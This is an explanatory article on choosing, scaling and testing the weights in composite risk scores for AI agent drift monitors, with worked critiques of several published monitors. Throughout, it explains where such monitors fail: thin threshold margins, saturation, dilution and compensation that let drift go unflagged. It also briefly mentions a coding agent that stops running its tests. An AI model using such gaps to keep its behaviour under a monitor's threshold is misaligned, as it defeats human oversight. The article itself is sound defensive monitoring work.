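# Choosing and testing the weights in composite risk scores for AI monitoring

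## What a composite risk score is and how AI monitors use one

A composite risk score is a single number that combines several measurements of a system's behaviour. Credit scores and university rankings have the same form. In AI monitoring, the system is usually an agent, which is a language model that works through a task over many steps by calling tools (reading a file, sending a message, running code). Agents sometimes hand part of the work to other agents. The monitor takes several measurements of the agent's behaviour, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alert when the total reaches a set limit.

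A more familiar safeguard is a list of rules, such as a ban on a particular tool or a limit on spending. These rules check one action at a time, so an agent's behaviour can change a great deal without any single action breaking one. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated three kinds of gradual change for 300 steps each, and the rule checks never fired. They had almost no chance of firing, because the simulated agent had no forbidden tool available and its chains of delegation stayed well short of the permitted limit of ten. The runs therefore illustrate the gap in rule checks more than they measure it. People build composite scores to catch this sort of gradual change, but somebody has to pick the weights, and whether an alert appears may depend on that choice.

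### The basic terms

A signal is one measured quantity that enters the score, such as how much the agent's choice of tools has changed or how risky its average action is. Most signals need a baseline, which is the recorded normal behaviour against which the monitor measures deviation. Fernandez takes the baseline from 50 steps of normal operation and never updates it. A baseline can also be updated as the agent runs, but drifted behaviour can then become part of it. This happened in one run of the same simulations, where a comparison detector that used the agent's own history as its reference peaked at 0.388 and fell to 0.270 by the end, although the agent was still drifting.

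Each signal $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, the number by which the formula multiplies it. The composite score $S$ is the sum of the products:

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n$$

The monitor raises an alert when the score $S$ reaches or exceeds a threshold $\theta$, or $S \geq \theta$. Builders usually make the weights add up to 1 and keep every signal between 0 and 1, so the score also stays between 0 and 1. The weight in the formula is called the nominal weight. It can differ from the signal's influence, which is how much of the variation in the score the signal accounts for.

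Two rates describe how well the alerts work. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases on which the monitor raises an alert, and the detection rate is the share of truly deviating cases on which it does. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 normal sessions and 50 sessions in which the agent really has drifted. If it raises an alert on 20 of the first and 40 of the second, its false-alarm rate is 2% and its detection rate is 80%. Lowering the threshold can only raise both rates or leave them where they are. (It is also worth noticing that a third of the alerts in this example are false, even though 2% sounds small. Normal sessions are simply much more common.)

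Discussions of weights often use the terms variance and correlation. Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. A signal with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here about 0.08, and is easier to interpret because it is in the signal's own units. Correlation measures how closely two signals follow a straight-line relationship, from −1 (one falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (they rise and fall in exact proportion). Two signals with a correlation near 1 contain largely the same information, so a score that includes both comes close to counting it twice.

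### A monitor with three signals

Fernandez's monitor, the Invariant Measurement Layer, uses three signals weighted 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The main experiments use a threshold of 0.20.

The first signal, with the weight of 0.40, is the shift in tool use. It compares the current mix of tools with the baseline mix by means of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two sets of proportions are. Call the current mix $P$ and the baseline mix $Q$. The calculation first takes the midpoint $M$ of the two, then measures how far each lies from that midpoint, and averages the two results:

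$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The result is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no tool in common. In the scenario that Fernandez calls tool drift, the agent starts with 75% safe actions, 20% intermediate ones and 5% risky ones, and moves steadily to 15%, 75% and 10%. The midpoint of those two mixes is 45%, 47.5% and 7.5%. The end mix lies 0.298 from it and the starting mix 0.274, so the divergence is 0.286. An agent that has turned its habits upside down therefore gets less than 0.3 on a signal whose scale runs to 1. (The monitor itself compares six separate tools instead of three classes, so its own figures come out a little differently.)

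The second signal, weighted 0.35, is mean action risk. Each tool has a risk rating fixed in advance, from 0.10 for reading a file to 0.90 for a risky delegation, and the signal is the average rating of the actions the agent took. Before drift, 72% of the actions had a rating of 0.10, 14% had 0.50, 6% had 0.60, 4% had 0.85 and 4% had 0.90, which averages to 0.248. Unlike the other two signals, this one does not use the baseline, so an agent doing exactly the job its operators approved still adds to the score, and adds more if the job requires riskier tools.

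The third signal, with the weight of 0.25, is the deviation in delegation depth. Depth counts how many hand-offs separate the original agent from the one doing the work. The signal takes the distance between the current mean depth and the baseline mean, divides it by twice the baseline standard deviation, and stops at 1:

$$x_3 = \min\left(\frac{|\text{mean depth} - \text{baseline mean}|}{2 \times \text{baseline standard deviation}},\ 1\right)$$

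If depth barely varied during the baseline period, the standard deviation is small and a modest increase is enough to reach the cap.

Fernandez reports the first two signals before and after tool drift. The third stays near zero because delegation depth does not change in that scenario.

| Signal | Weight | Before drift | Contribution | After tool drift | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in tool use | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.2432 | 0.097 |
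| Mean action risk | 0.35 | 0.248 | 0.087 | 0.3465 | 0.121 |
| Deviation in delegation depth | 0.25 | near 0 | 0 | near 0 | 0 |
| Composite score | | | 0.147 | | 0.219 |

The drifted mean risk of 0.3465 is lower than the agent's last actions alone would suggest, presumably because the formula averages over the whole run, including its uneventful start.

The published scores, 0.1535 and 0.2167, differ slightly from the sums in the table because the monitor smooths its output. At each step the new score is 15% of the latest weighted sum and 85% of the previous score. This moving average reduces step-to-step noise but adds some delay. After a sudden jump, the smoothed score takes ten steps to cover about 80% of the distance to the new level. Both the smoothed and unsmoothed scores are below 0.20 before drift and above it afterwards.

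The margins are small, though. Before any drift, the weighted sum is already almost three quarters of the threshold, even though Fernandez describes this stretch as a close match to the baseline. After 250 steps of drift, which leave the agent behaving very differently, the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.019. The smoothed score first crossed 0.20 at step 256, about 206 steps after the drift began. A second scenario, context drift, simulates a change in the agent's instructions and moves the mix to 20% safe, 60% intermediate and 20% risky. The result was nearly the same. The score crossed the threshold at step 258 and ended at 0.213.

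In the delegation drift case, the mix of tools stays near the baseline while the depth of delegation climbs from 1 to 5. The score crosses the 0.20 threshold at step 130 and finishes at 0.389. The third signal reaches its cap of 1.0 by step 170 and from then on contributes 0.25, which exceeds the threshold without the other two signals. This alert rests on a single signal at its maximum, while the other rests on two moderate signals that together just reach the threshold, so the two alerts probably aren't equally sensitive to the choice of weights.

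Fernandez gives no reason for choosing weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and uses them in every experiment. Only the threshold varies, in a plot of how long each kind of drift takes to detect at different settings. Delegation drift is detected first at all of them. In simulations of 1,000 steps, tool drift ends at 0.229, only a little above the 0.20 threshold. In a test on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, six runs with different random seeds end at an average of 0.343. Fernandez mentions learning the weights from human feedback only as future work. The paper also reports no false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how often an agent that starts at 0.15 would exceed 0.20 by chance.

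The values in the table call for caution because they come from one simulated run with one random seed. The paper's live test on the workflow tool n8n is also a poor example for working through the calculation, because the printed signals and weights give a score of about 0.315, but the paper reports 0.403.

### Other scores of the same form

Most published agent monitors that produce a single number use a weighted sum, usually with just as little justification for the weights. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes what is probably the most elaborate example, the Agent Stability Index, for systems of several cooperating agents. The index combines 12 metrics in four groups, taking a plain average of the three metrics in each group. It then weights response consistency at 0.30, tool use at 0.25, coordination between agents at 0.25, and behavioural boundaries at 0.20. The baseline is the first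 20 interactions. The scale runs in the opposite direction to a risk score, with 1 meaning perfect stability, and an alert is triggered when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath gives no reason for the four weights and doesn't test them, and some of their consequences look unintended. Rath calls the rate at which humans have to step in and correct the system "the ultimate drift indicator". But this metric is one of three in the boundaries group, which has the lowest weight, so its effective weight is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. If it fell from 1 to 0 while the other 11 metrics stayed perfect, the index would be 0.93 and there would be no alert. Response consistency is the only group whose collapse would trigger an alert by itself. If the whole boundaries group fell to zero, the index would be 0.80, and if tool use or coordination did, it would be 0.75,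 which is not below the threshold.

The evidence for the index comes entirely from simulation. Rath reports that, across 847 simulated workflows, task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, but both figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about drift. They cannot show that 0.30 is a better weight for response consistency than 0.20.

A simpler score, with only two signals at the top level, belongs to a framework in which operators write down a contract for an agent: a list of constraints on what it may do and how it should behave. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines a drift score as

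$$D = w_c \times \text{compliance gap} + w_d \times \text{distribution shift}$$

The compliance gap is the share of constraints that the agent is currently breaking. Each constraint has its own weight, so the score contains a second layer of weights. The distribution shift is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time between the agent's recent actions and those in a reference session that followed the contract. The original paper left the two top-level weights to "application-specific tuning", with the heavier one on compliance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a follow-up published some months later, gave the default values as 0.6 for compliance and 0.4 for distribution shift. It also disclosed formulas that the first paper had withheld under a patent claim.

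This score comes with more reasoning than the other two. Bhardwaj describes the compliance gap as a lagging indicator, because it moves only after the agent has broken a constraint, and the distribution shift as a leading one, because it can move earlier. That is a good reason to use both signals, but if anything it seems to support giving the distribution shift the larger weight, whereas the defaults are 0.6 for the compliance gap and 0.4 for the distribution shift. With these defaults, a change in habits as large as the full tool drift described above (a divergence of 0.286) would add only 0.11 to the score. Bhardwaj does give one reason to weight compliance more heavily, which is that the distribution shift becomes noisy when an agent has few kinds of action to choose from.

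It is also the only one of the three whose weights were tested at all. Bhardwaj varied all the weights by 20% in three conditions: the defaults, a stricter setting with higher penalties for violations and lower baseline scores, and a more lenient setting with the reverse. Bhardwaj reports that the findings were robust, meaning that they kept their direction and statistical significance in all three. But those findings compare agents with and without a contract, so their robustness doesn't show whether a particular alert would still have appeared. The experiments could not have shown much about alerts anyway, because the highest drift score reported in the long sessions was 0.264, well below the alert threshold. Bhardwaj leaves a systematic exploration of the possible weights to future work.

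Composite scores are also used outside language-model agents. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a system for monitoring automated decisions such as credit scoring, in which every signal is a yes-or-no trigger and the score is the weighted share of triggers that have fired. A measurement just over its limit therefore counts as much as one far over it. When an operator switches off one of the monitors, the formula rescales the remaining weights. At least one recent system, *SAHOO* (2026), fits the four weights of its Goal Drift Index to expert-labelled examples instead of setting them by hand.

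### The choices a builder has to make

Designing any of these scores involves the same series of decisions, whether or not the designer writes them down. The order matters because each decision determines what the next one means. A weight of 0.40 is hard to interpret without knowing the signal's scale, and a threshold of 0.20 applies only to one particular set of weights.

1. Which signals enter the score, and which baseline they refer to.
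2. How to scale the signals so that a given value is comparably unusual on each of them.
3. Which aggregation rule combines them: a weighted sum, a maximum or something else.
4. What the weights are, and on what grounds.
5. Where the threshold lies for those weights, given how many false alarms the people who read the alerts can handle.
6. Which other answers to the first five questions would have been just as reasonable, and whether the alerts survive them.

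## Scaling the signals and checking how much each one counts

Scaling is meant to make a value of 0.5 about as unusual on one signal as on another. Fernandez's three signals all run from 0 to 1, but a shared range doesn't make equal values equally unusual. Tool drift raised the shift in tool use only to 0.24, while delegation drift raised the deviation in depth to its cap. As a result, the shift in tool use, which has the largest weight, added much less to the score than the deviation in depth, which has the smallest.

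### Four ways to scale a signal

Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest observed value and divides by the range:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Min-max scaling depends entirely on the two most extreme observations. Suppose a signal lies between 0.02 and 0.10 in 999 normal sessions, and one broken session gives 0.90. The highest normal value, 0.10, then becomes 0.09, so all the normal sessions fall in the bottom tenth of the scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to country indices written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a common remedy, which the Environmental Sustainability Index uses. The index lowers every value above the 97.5th percentile to that percentile, and raises every value below the 2.5th percentile to that one. A monitor should trim values like this only when it sets the scale, because trimming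 live values would remove the extremes it is meant to detect. Min-max scaling can also exaggerate small changes. If mean action risk stayed between 0.24 and 0.26 during the baseline period, a change of 0.01 would cover half the scale.

Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so a value of 2 means two standard deviations above the mean. The result has no upper limit, so one extreme signal can dominate the sum. That may be undesirable in a country index, but it is often fine in a monitor, where one wildly abnormal signal can be enough to justify an alert. Outliers in the baseline are more of a problem, because they inflate the standard deviation and make every later deviation look smaller.

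Ranking replaces each value with its position in the list. Outliers can't distort ranks, but the distances between values are lost. In the OECD's worked example, which ranks 23 countries by average years of schooling, Austria (8.4 years) and Hungary (9.1) are one place apart, while Hungary and Israel (9.6) are seven places apart despite the smaller gap in years. A worse drawback of ranking agents against each other is that no agent's rank changes if a model update makes the whole fleet drift in the same way.

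Tail probabilities measure how rarely normal behaviour produces a value this high. The simplest version is a count: if 3 of 1,000 baseline windows reached the current value, the tail probability is 0.003. Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, instead fit a distribution to the output of an anomaly detector. With a normal distribution of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the scaled value is

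$$x' = \max\left(0,\ \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)\right)$$

where erf is the error function. This gives 0 at or below the mean, 0.68 at one standard deviation above it, 0.95 at two and 0.997 at three. No outlier can dominate the sum, but very large deviations become hard to tell apart, since three standard deviations and ten differ by only 0.003. Taking the negative logarithm of the tail probability restores the difference, at the price of losing the upper limit.

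Kriegel and colleagues measured the error of each scaling by averaging the outlier probability given to normal points and the normal probability given to true outliers. On artificial data, the local outlier factor, a detector that compares how crowded a point's surroundings are with those of its neighbours, had an error of 21.6% with min-max scaling, 2.3% with the normal distribution and 25.0% with ranks. Ranks spread normal points evenly from 0 to 1, so the average normal point gets 0.5, which contributes 25% to the error after averaging. On handwritten digits, the normal distribution cut the same detector's error from 33.8% to 13.3%. For one other detector, though, the error rose from 53.7% to 58.0%.

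Their experiments on combining detectors are closer to a composite score. They averaged four detectors and measured how often a random outlier scored higher than a random normal case. On network-intrusion data the figure was 0.910 without scaling, 0.939 with a form of standardising and 0.941 with their own method. On images the figures, in the same order, were 0.771, 0.805 and 0.800. Using some sensible scaling therefore mattered more than picking the best one. When they averaged several versions of one detector on the images, scaling changed almost nothing (0.7898 against 0.7902), presumably because the versions already shared a scale.

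The constants for any scaling method should come from a fixed period. The OECD points out that when a new observation falls outside the old min-max range, updating the range changes every scaled value, so past values have to be recalculated. Keeping the old range avoids this but allows values above 1. It is probably best to freeze a monitor's constants together with its baseline, and to set the threshold again whenever the constants change.

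### When normal behaviour already scores high

A deviation score should be close to zero when nothing has deviated, but Fernandez's score is already 0.147 during normal work, or 73% of the threshold. Action risk contributes 0.087 of that and tool use 0.060. The offset arises mainly because the score uses mean action risk itself rather than its change from normal. It is easy to miss in a plot of the smoothed score, which starts at about 0.01 in the LangGraph runs, presumably because the moving average begins at zero and rises gradually.

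Some of the 0.060 is unavoidable, because two samples of the same habits almost never match exactly. With six tools and two samples of 50 steps, chance alone gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.04, well below the reported 0.150.

The offset is harmless as long as the weights and the agent's job stay the same, because subtracting 0.087 from both the score and the threshold would not change any alerts. But if an agent's approved job has a mean risk of 0.40 and its tool-use signal is also 0.150, its score is 0.060 + 0.140 = 0.200, which is enough for an alert with no drift. Similarly, if the original agent's weight on action risk is raised to 0.70 and the other two weights shrink in proportion, its normal score becomes 0.201. Someone testing different weights against a fixed threshold would record this as an alert that depends on the weights, although the offset caused it.

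The remedy is to subtract the expected normal value, as Kriegel and colleagues do for detectors that give normal points a score of 1 instead of 0:

$$x' = \max(0,\ x - \text{normal value})$$

Mean action risk has a normal value of 0.248. Subtracting this gives 0 for normal work and lowers the value after tool drift from 0.3465 to 0.0985. The weighted sum is now 0.060 before drift and 0.132 after it, so it needs a new threshold. The builder should also divide by the signal's normal spread, because 0.0985 looks small on a scale that runs to 1. Individual ratings in the baseline have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the mean of 50 independent actions has a standard deviation of about 0.036. Over a window of 50 actions, a rise of 0.0985 is therefore 2.8 standard deviations.

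Cutting off negative values loses information. Kriegel and colleagues accept this because differences among normal points don't interest them, but for an agent a fall in risk can matter too. A coding agent that stops running its tests might look safer on this signal, because executing code has a high risk rating. The absolute distance from the normal value would catch that. An operator may also reasonably want to watch the level itself, since the riskiness of an agent's work can matter even when it hasn't changed. A separate limit on mean risk seems better for this, because its meaning doesn't change with the weights.

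### Caps and saturation

The deviation in delegation depth has nearly the opposite fault. It saturates, reaching its cap of 1 at two baseline standard deviations and staying there however much further the depth rises. Some cap is sensible in a sum, but a saturated signal always adds its full weight, so the score no longer shows whether the problem is getting worse.

The standard deviation in the formula determines where the cap falls. Fernandez appears to use the spread of single steps, but the signal compares means over many steps, and means vary much less. For 50 independent steps, a shift of two single-step standard deviations is about 14 standard deviations of the mean, so the signal would stay far below the cap even after a lot of real change. If the agent always delegates to the same depth during the baseline period, as it does in the tool drift simulation, the standard deviation is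 zero and the formula is undefined. The formula therefore needs a minimum standard deviation, and that minimum then determines how quickly the signal saturates.

A quick check is to count how often each signal reaches its cap in the logs. If this happens regularly in normal sessions, the cap is too low. If it happens only in incidents, the monitor can still detect them, but the score can't rank them by severity.

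### Why a weight is not a measure of influence

Even after the builder has removed the offsets and chosen sensible caps, a weight of 0.40 on tool use does not mean that tool use makes up 40% of the score. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) shows why with a small example in which a university dean rates staff on three equally weighted measures. The same numbers apply to a monitor that gives each of three signals a weight of 1/3. Here, a signal's influence is its squared correlation with the score.

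| Signal | Weight | Influence if depth has a variance of 7, the others 1, and none correlate | Influence if variances are equal and tool use and risk have a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation depth | 1/3 | 0.778 | 0.227 |
| Shift in tool use | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.657 |
| Mean action risk | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.657 |

(Paruolo and colleagues print 0.016 where the table has 0.111. This looks like an arithmetic slip, since their own general formula gives 1/9, and the influences of uncorrelated signals have to add up to 1.)

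With unequal variances, the score mostly measures delegation depth, even though the formula weights all three signals equally. Standardising the signals corrects this but leaves their correlations unchanged. In the last column, tool use and risk each have almost three times the influence of depth because they rise and fall together. This correlation is to be expected, since the monitor calculates both signals from the same log of tool calls.

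Even when the signals have equal variances and are uncorrelated, a signal's share of the score's variance doesn't equal its weight, because its contribution grows with the square of the weight. Weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would give shares of 46%, 36% and 18%.

The weights in a sum give the exchange rate between signals. With weights of 0.40 and 0.25, a 0.10 fall in the tool-use shift cancels a 0.16 rise in the depth deviation. This holds whatever the data look like, so the weights have a definite meaning, but it differs from the one most people have in mind when they set them.

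Squared correlation has a limitation of its own, which is that it only picks up straight-line relationships. A signal with a cap may well have a curved one. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

$$\eta_i^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[S \mid x_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

The term $\mathrm{E}[S \mid x_i]$ is the average composite score among cases with a given value of signal $i$. If this average changes a great deal as the signal changes, the ratio is near 1, and if it stays flat, the ratio is 0. Put another way, the ratio is the share of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if the signal stayed fixed. For a straight-line relationship it equals the squared correlation. When signals correlate, the ratios can add up to more than 1, as in the last column above, where they come to 1.54.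 (The first-order index in a later section is the same ratio, applied to the builder's uncertain choices instead of the signals.)

### What the correlation ratio found in six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues calculated the ratio for six well-known indices. For each index, they divided every component's weight by that of a reference component with the highest weight, and did the same for influence. The table gives the component for which they found the largest gap between the two results.

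| Index | Component | Relative weight | Relative influence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index 2010 | Life expectancy | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Index of African Governance | Human development | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Shanghai university ranking | Academic performance per head | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Times Higher Education ranking | Recruiter review | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Human Development Index 2009 | School enrolment | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
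| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable World | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of income but almost the same influence. The index's four indicators have correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with each other, so they rank countries similarly and the weights make little difference. In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some components are negatively correlated and partly cancel out, and two components with identical weights have influences of 0.64 and 0.06.

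Part of the gap arises because the method compares weights with a quantity that depends on their squares. An index with unequal weights would therefore show a gap even if its components were independent. This can't explain the results for African governance or the Sustainable Society Index, where the components being compared have equal weights. The 2010 Human Development Index did well, but its three components had similar variances and correlations, so equal weights were unlikely to produce a large gap.

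### When no weights give the intended influence

The obvious response is to work backwards and look for weights that produce the influence the builder wants. For straight-line relationships, Paruolo and colleagues derive the answer directly. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the signals (their variances on the diagonal, and elsewhere a measure of how each pair varies together), and let $z_i^2$ be the desired influence of signal $i$ relative to signal 1. Then

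$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1} g}{\mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma^{-1} g}, \qquad g_i = z_i \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{ii}}{\sigma_{11}}}$$

where $\sigma_{ii}$ is the variance of signal $i$ and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The solution is unique. If it includes a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights will do.

This can happen with just two signals. Suppose tool use and action risk have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, and the builder wants risk to have a quarter of the influence of tool use. Setting the weight on risk to zero makes the score identical to tool use, but risk still has a squared correlation of 0.64 with the score. Reducing its influence to a quarter of tool use's requires a negative weight, and the formula gives 2 for tool use and −1 for risk. The monitor would then wrongly lower its score when the agent's actions became riskier but its tool use stayed the same.

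Four of the five indices that use a weighted sum needed at least one negative weight. The Sustainable Society Index did not, despite its large gap.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) extends the search to curved relationships. Its program tries different weights until the components' shares of influence are as close as possible to the intended shares. It works well when correlations are weak. The Water Retention Index, which covers 4,789 European river catchments, gives five components a weight of 0.20 each, but their shares of influence ranged from 0.096 to 0.313. Changing the weights to between 0.10 and 0.29 brought all five shares to 0.200.

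The Resource Governance Index, which covers the oil, gas and mining sectors of 58 countries, was a harder case. Its designers wanted reporting practices to count for 0.40 and three other components for 0.20 each. The actual share of reporting practices was 0.303, and the program could reach the target only by giving one of the other components a weight of −0.46. When negative weights were ruled out, it put almost all the weight on reporting practices and none on the other three, which still had shares of 0.19 to 0.26 because they were correlated with reporting practices.

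Dropping components that the rest already cover may be acceptable in a ranking of countries, but it is a much worse idea in a monitor, because an incident may be the moment when two signals stop moving together. Becker and colleagues advise against applying the optimised weights blindly, and treat them as a way to find out which weights matter.

### Measuring influence from logged data

A team with logs can calculate all of this in an afternoon. A workable procedure is:

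1. Collect the scaled signals and the unsmoothed score from several hundred normal windows that don't overlap. Overlap and smoothing both make the sample look larger than it is.
2. Plot the score against each signal and calculate the squared correlation.
3. For the correlation ratio, sort the windows by the signal, split them into ten equal groups and average the score within each group. The variance of the ten averages divided by the variance of all the scores is the ratio. Noise alone gives about 0.09 with 100 windows and 0.009 with 1,000, so small samples flatter useless signals. (Becker and colleagues fit a smooth curve instead of using groups.)
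4. Separate a signal's own effect from what it shares with the others. Predict the signal from the other signals with a linear regression, keep the part that the regression can't predict, and repeat step 3 with that part. If the signal's own effect is close to zero, small changes in its weight will do little. If it exceeds the full ratio, the signal tends to move against the others.
5. Divide each ratio from step 3 by their total and compare the results with the intended shares.
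6. Repeat everything on logs from incidents or simulated drift.

The last step matters because a signal's influence depends on the data as well as the formula. In Fernandez's tool drift simulation, delegation depth never changes, so it has no influence whatever its weight. Tool use supplies 52% of the 0.072 rise in the weighted sum, and action risk supplies 48%. In the delegation scenario, depth supplies essentially all of the rise. A team that looked only at normal traffic with a constant depth might conclude that the signal is useless and remove it. The monitor would then miss the kind of drift it detects fastest.

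Measuring each signal's influence on normal traffic shows which signals push ordinary sessions towards the threshold and cause false alarms, while measuring it during incidents shows which ones produce the detections. A signal with a lot of influence on normal traffic but little during incidents is mostly adding noise, and should probably have a smaller weight or a longer averaging window. Real incidents are rare, so the incident figures will often come from simulated drift and are only as realistic as the simulation.

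## Choosing between a sum, a maximum and other ways to combine signals

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the scaled signals into one score. Most agent monitors use a weighted sum. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how they score a case with one very high signal compared with a case in which every signal is slightly high.

### The main rules

The table applies five rules to Fernandez's three signals. The weighted rules use the weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In the last column, delegation depth is at its cap of 1 and the other two signals have their normal values. The notation $x_{(1)}$ means the highest signal and $x_{(2)}$ the second highest.

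| Rule | Formula | Normal work | After tool drift | Depth at its cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $\sum_i w_i x_i$ | 0.147 | 0.219 | 0.397 |
| Weighted geometric mean | $\prod_i x_i^{w_i}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.287 |
| Maximum | $\max_i x_i$ | 0.248 | 0.347 | 1 |
| Mean of the top two | $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_{(1)} + x_{(2)})$ | 0.199 | 0.295 | 0.624 |
| Noisy-OR | $1 - \prod_i (1 - x_i)$ | 0.361 | 0.505 | 1 |

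A higher number in one row than in another means nothing by itself, because each rule needs its own threshold.

The geometric mean multiplies the signals, so a single signal at 0 makes the whole score 0. Delegation depth stays at 0 throughout tool drift, so the score does too. The geometric mean is therefore a poor choice for most risk scores. It suits scores where high values are good, because one very bad component then pulls the total down.

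The maximum depends on good scaling even more than the sum does. In Fernandez's data, the shift in tool use after the drift (0.243) is lower than mean action risk during normal work (0.248), so a maximum of the unadjusted signals would not reflect the shift. The mean of the top $k$ signals lies between the two rules. It equals the maximum when $k = 1$ and the plain average when $k$ is the number of signals.

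Noisy-OR treats each signal as the probability that something is wrong and, assuming the signals are independent, calculates the probability that at least one is correct. Two signals of 0.5 give 0.75. When the signals are small, the result is close to their unweighted sum. Offsets cause the same problem as in a sum, so ten signals that are each 0.1 during normal work already give 0.65.

Two further rules need to know how the signals normally behave. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the whole set of signals lies from its normal average, taking into account how the signals usually vary together:

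$$D = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the list of current values, $\mu$ the list of normal means and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix from the baseline. Suppose tool use and action risk are standardised and have a correlation of 0.7. If tool use rises two standard deviations above its mean and action risk stays at its mean, the distance is 2.80. If action risk then also rises by two standard deviations, the distance falls to 2.17, because the two signals normally rise together. This helps to show when two signals have stopped moving together, but it is awkward in a risk score, because here the score falls as the agent's actions become riskier. The distance also increases when a signal falls below normal.

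Fisher's method combines the tail probabilities from the previous section. If $p_i$ is the tail probability of signal $i$, the score is

$$F = -2 \sum_i \ln p_i$$

When behaviour is normal and the $n$ signals are independent, $F$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold directly. Three signals that each have a tail probability of 0.05 combine to about 0.006. One signal at 0.001 and two at 0.5 combine to about 0.011, so including the two ordinary signals raises the tail probability about tenfold.

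The independence assumption matters here. If two signals are copies of each other, a threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1% actually gives 3.6%. Fernandez's tool-use and risk signals are likely to be correlated, so a builder should set the threshold from baseline scores instead of the chi-squared table. (Fisher's method and noisy-OR are also closer than they look. If the builder scales each signal as 1 minus its tail probability, noisy-OR becomes 1 minus the product of the tail probabilities, which ranks cases in exactly the same order as $F$.)

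### Compensation and dilution

Compensation, where a low value on one signal offsets a high value on another, is a long-standing complaint about composite indicators. In *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, Nardo and colleagues (2005) list as a drawback that an index "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions". For example, in an equal-weight sum of standardised signals, an agent whose tool use is three standard deviations above normal and whose action risk is three below scores zero.

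Cutting off negative values, as in the previous section, stops this kind of cancellation. The sum can still dilute a single abnormal signal, because every signal adds its own random variation. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for all of that variation, so a single abnormal signal must be larger to cross it.

A small weight also limits how much a signal can add to the score. In Fernandez's monitor, delegation depth can add at most 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.20. Suppose the builder removes the normal offset, then adds a fourth signal with a weight of 0.25 and shrinks the other weights in proportion. Depth can then add at most 0.1875, so at the same threshold an agent with extreme delegation and no other symptoms would no longer cause an alert, even though the builder never decided that delegation mattered less.

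Tool use has the largest weight, 0.40, but that doesn't guarantee an alert either. Its divergence must reach 0.50 to meet the threshold alone, and the full change of habits in the tool drift scenario produces a divergence of only 0.286.

### A calculation with three signals

How much dilution hurts detection depends on what the deviation looks like. Suppose three independent signals each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 during normal work. An equal-weight sum and a maximum each have a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate.

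The sum of the three signals has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3} = 1.73$. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.33 in 1% of cases, so the sum's threshold is $2.33 \times 1.73 = 4.03$. For the maximum, all three signals must stay below the threshold in 99% of normal cases. Each one must therefore stay below it in $0.99^{1/3}$, or 99.67%, of cases, which puts the threshold at 2.71.

If one signal shifts by 3, the mean of the sum is 3, which is 1.03 below the sum's threshold, so the sum detects 28% of cases. The maximum detects 62%, because the shifted signal's mean is 0.29 above the maximum's threshold.

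If the deviation is spread evenly instead, each signal shifts by 1.73, and the overall distance from normal is still $\sqrt{3 \times 1.73^2} = 3$. The sum then has a mean of 5.20 and detects 75% of cases. The maximum detects only 41%, because each signal's mean is well below the threshold of 2.71.

| Rule, at a 1% false-alarm rate | One signal shifts by 3 | All three shift by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
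| Equal-weight sum | 28% | 75% |
| Maximum | 62% | 41% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 48% |
| Fisher's method | 52% | 71% |

The right rule therefore depends on how many signals the builder expects to shift. The maximum is better if a compromised agent would probably show up on one signal, such as a sudden burst of delegation, while the sum is better if gradual drift would move every signal a little. When signals are independent, the Mahalanobis distance depends only on the length of the shift, so it detects both kinds equally well if they have the same length. Fisher's method is a reasonable choice for a builder who doesn't know what to expect.

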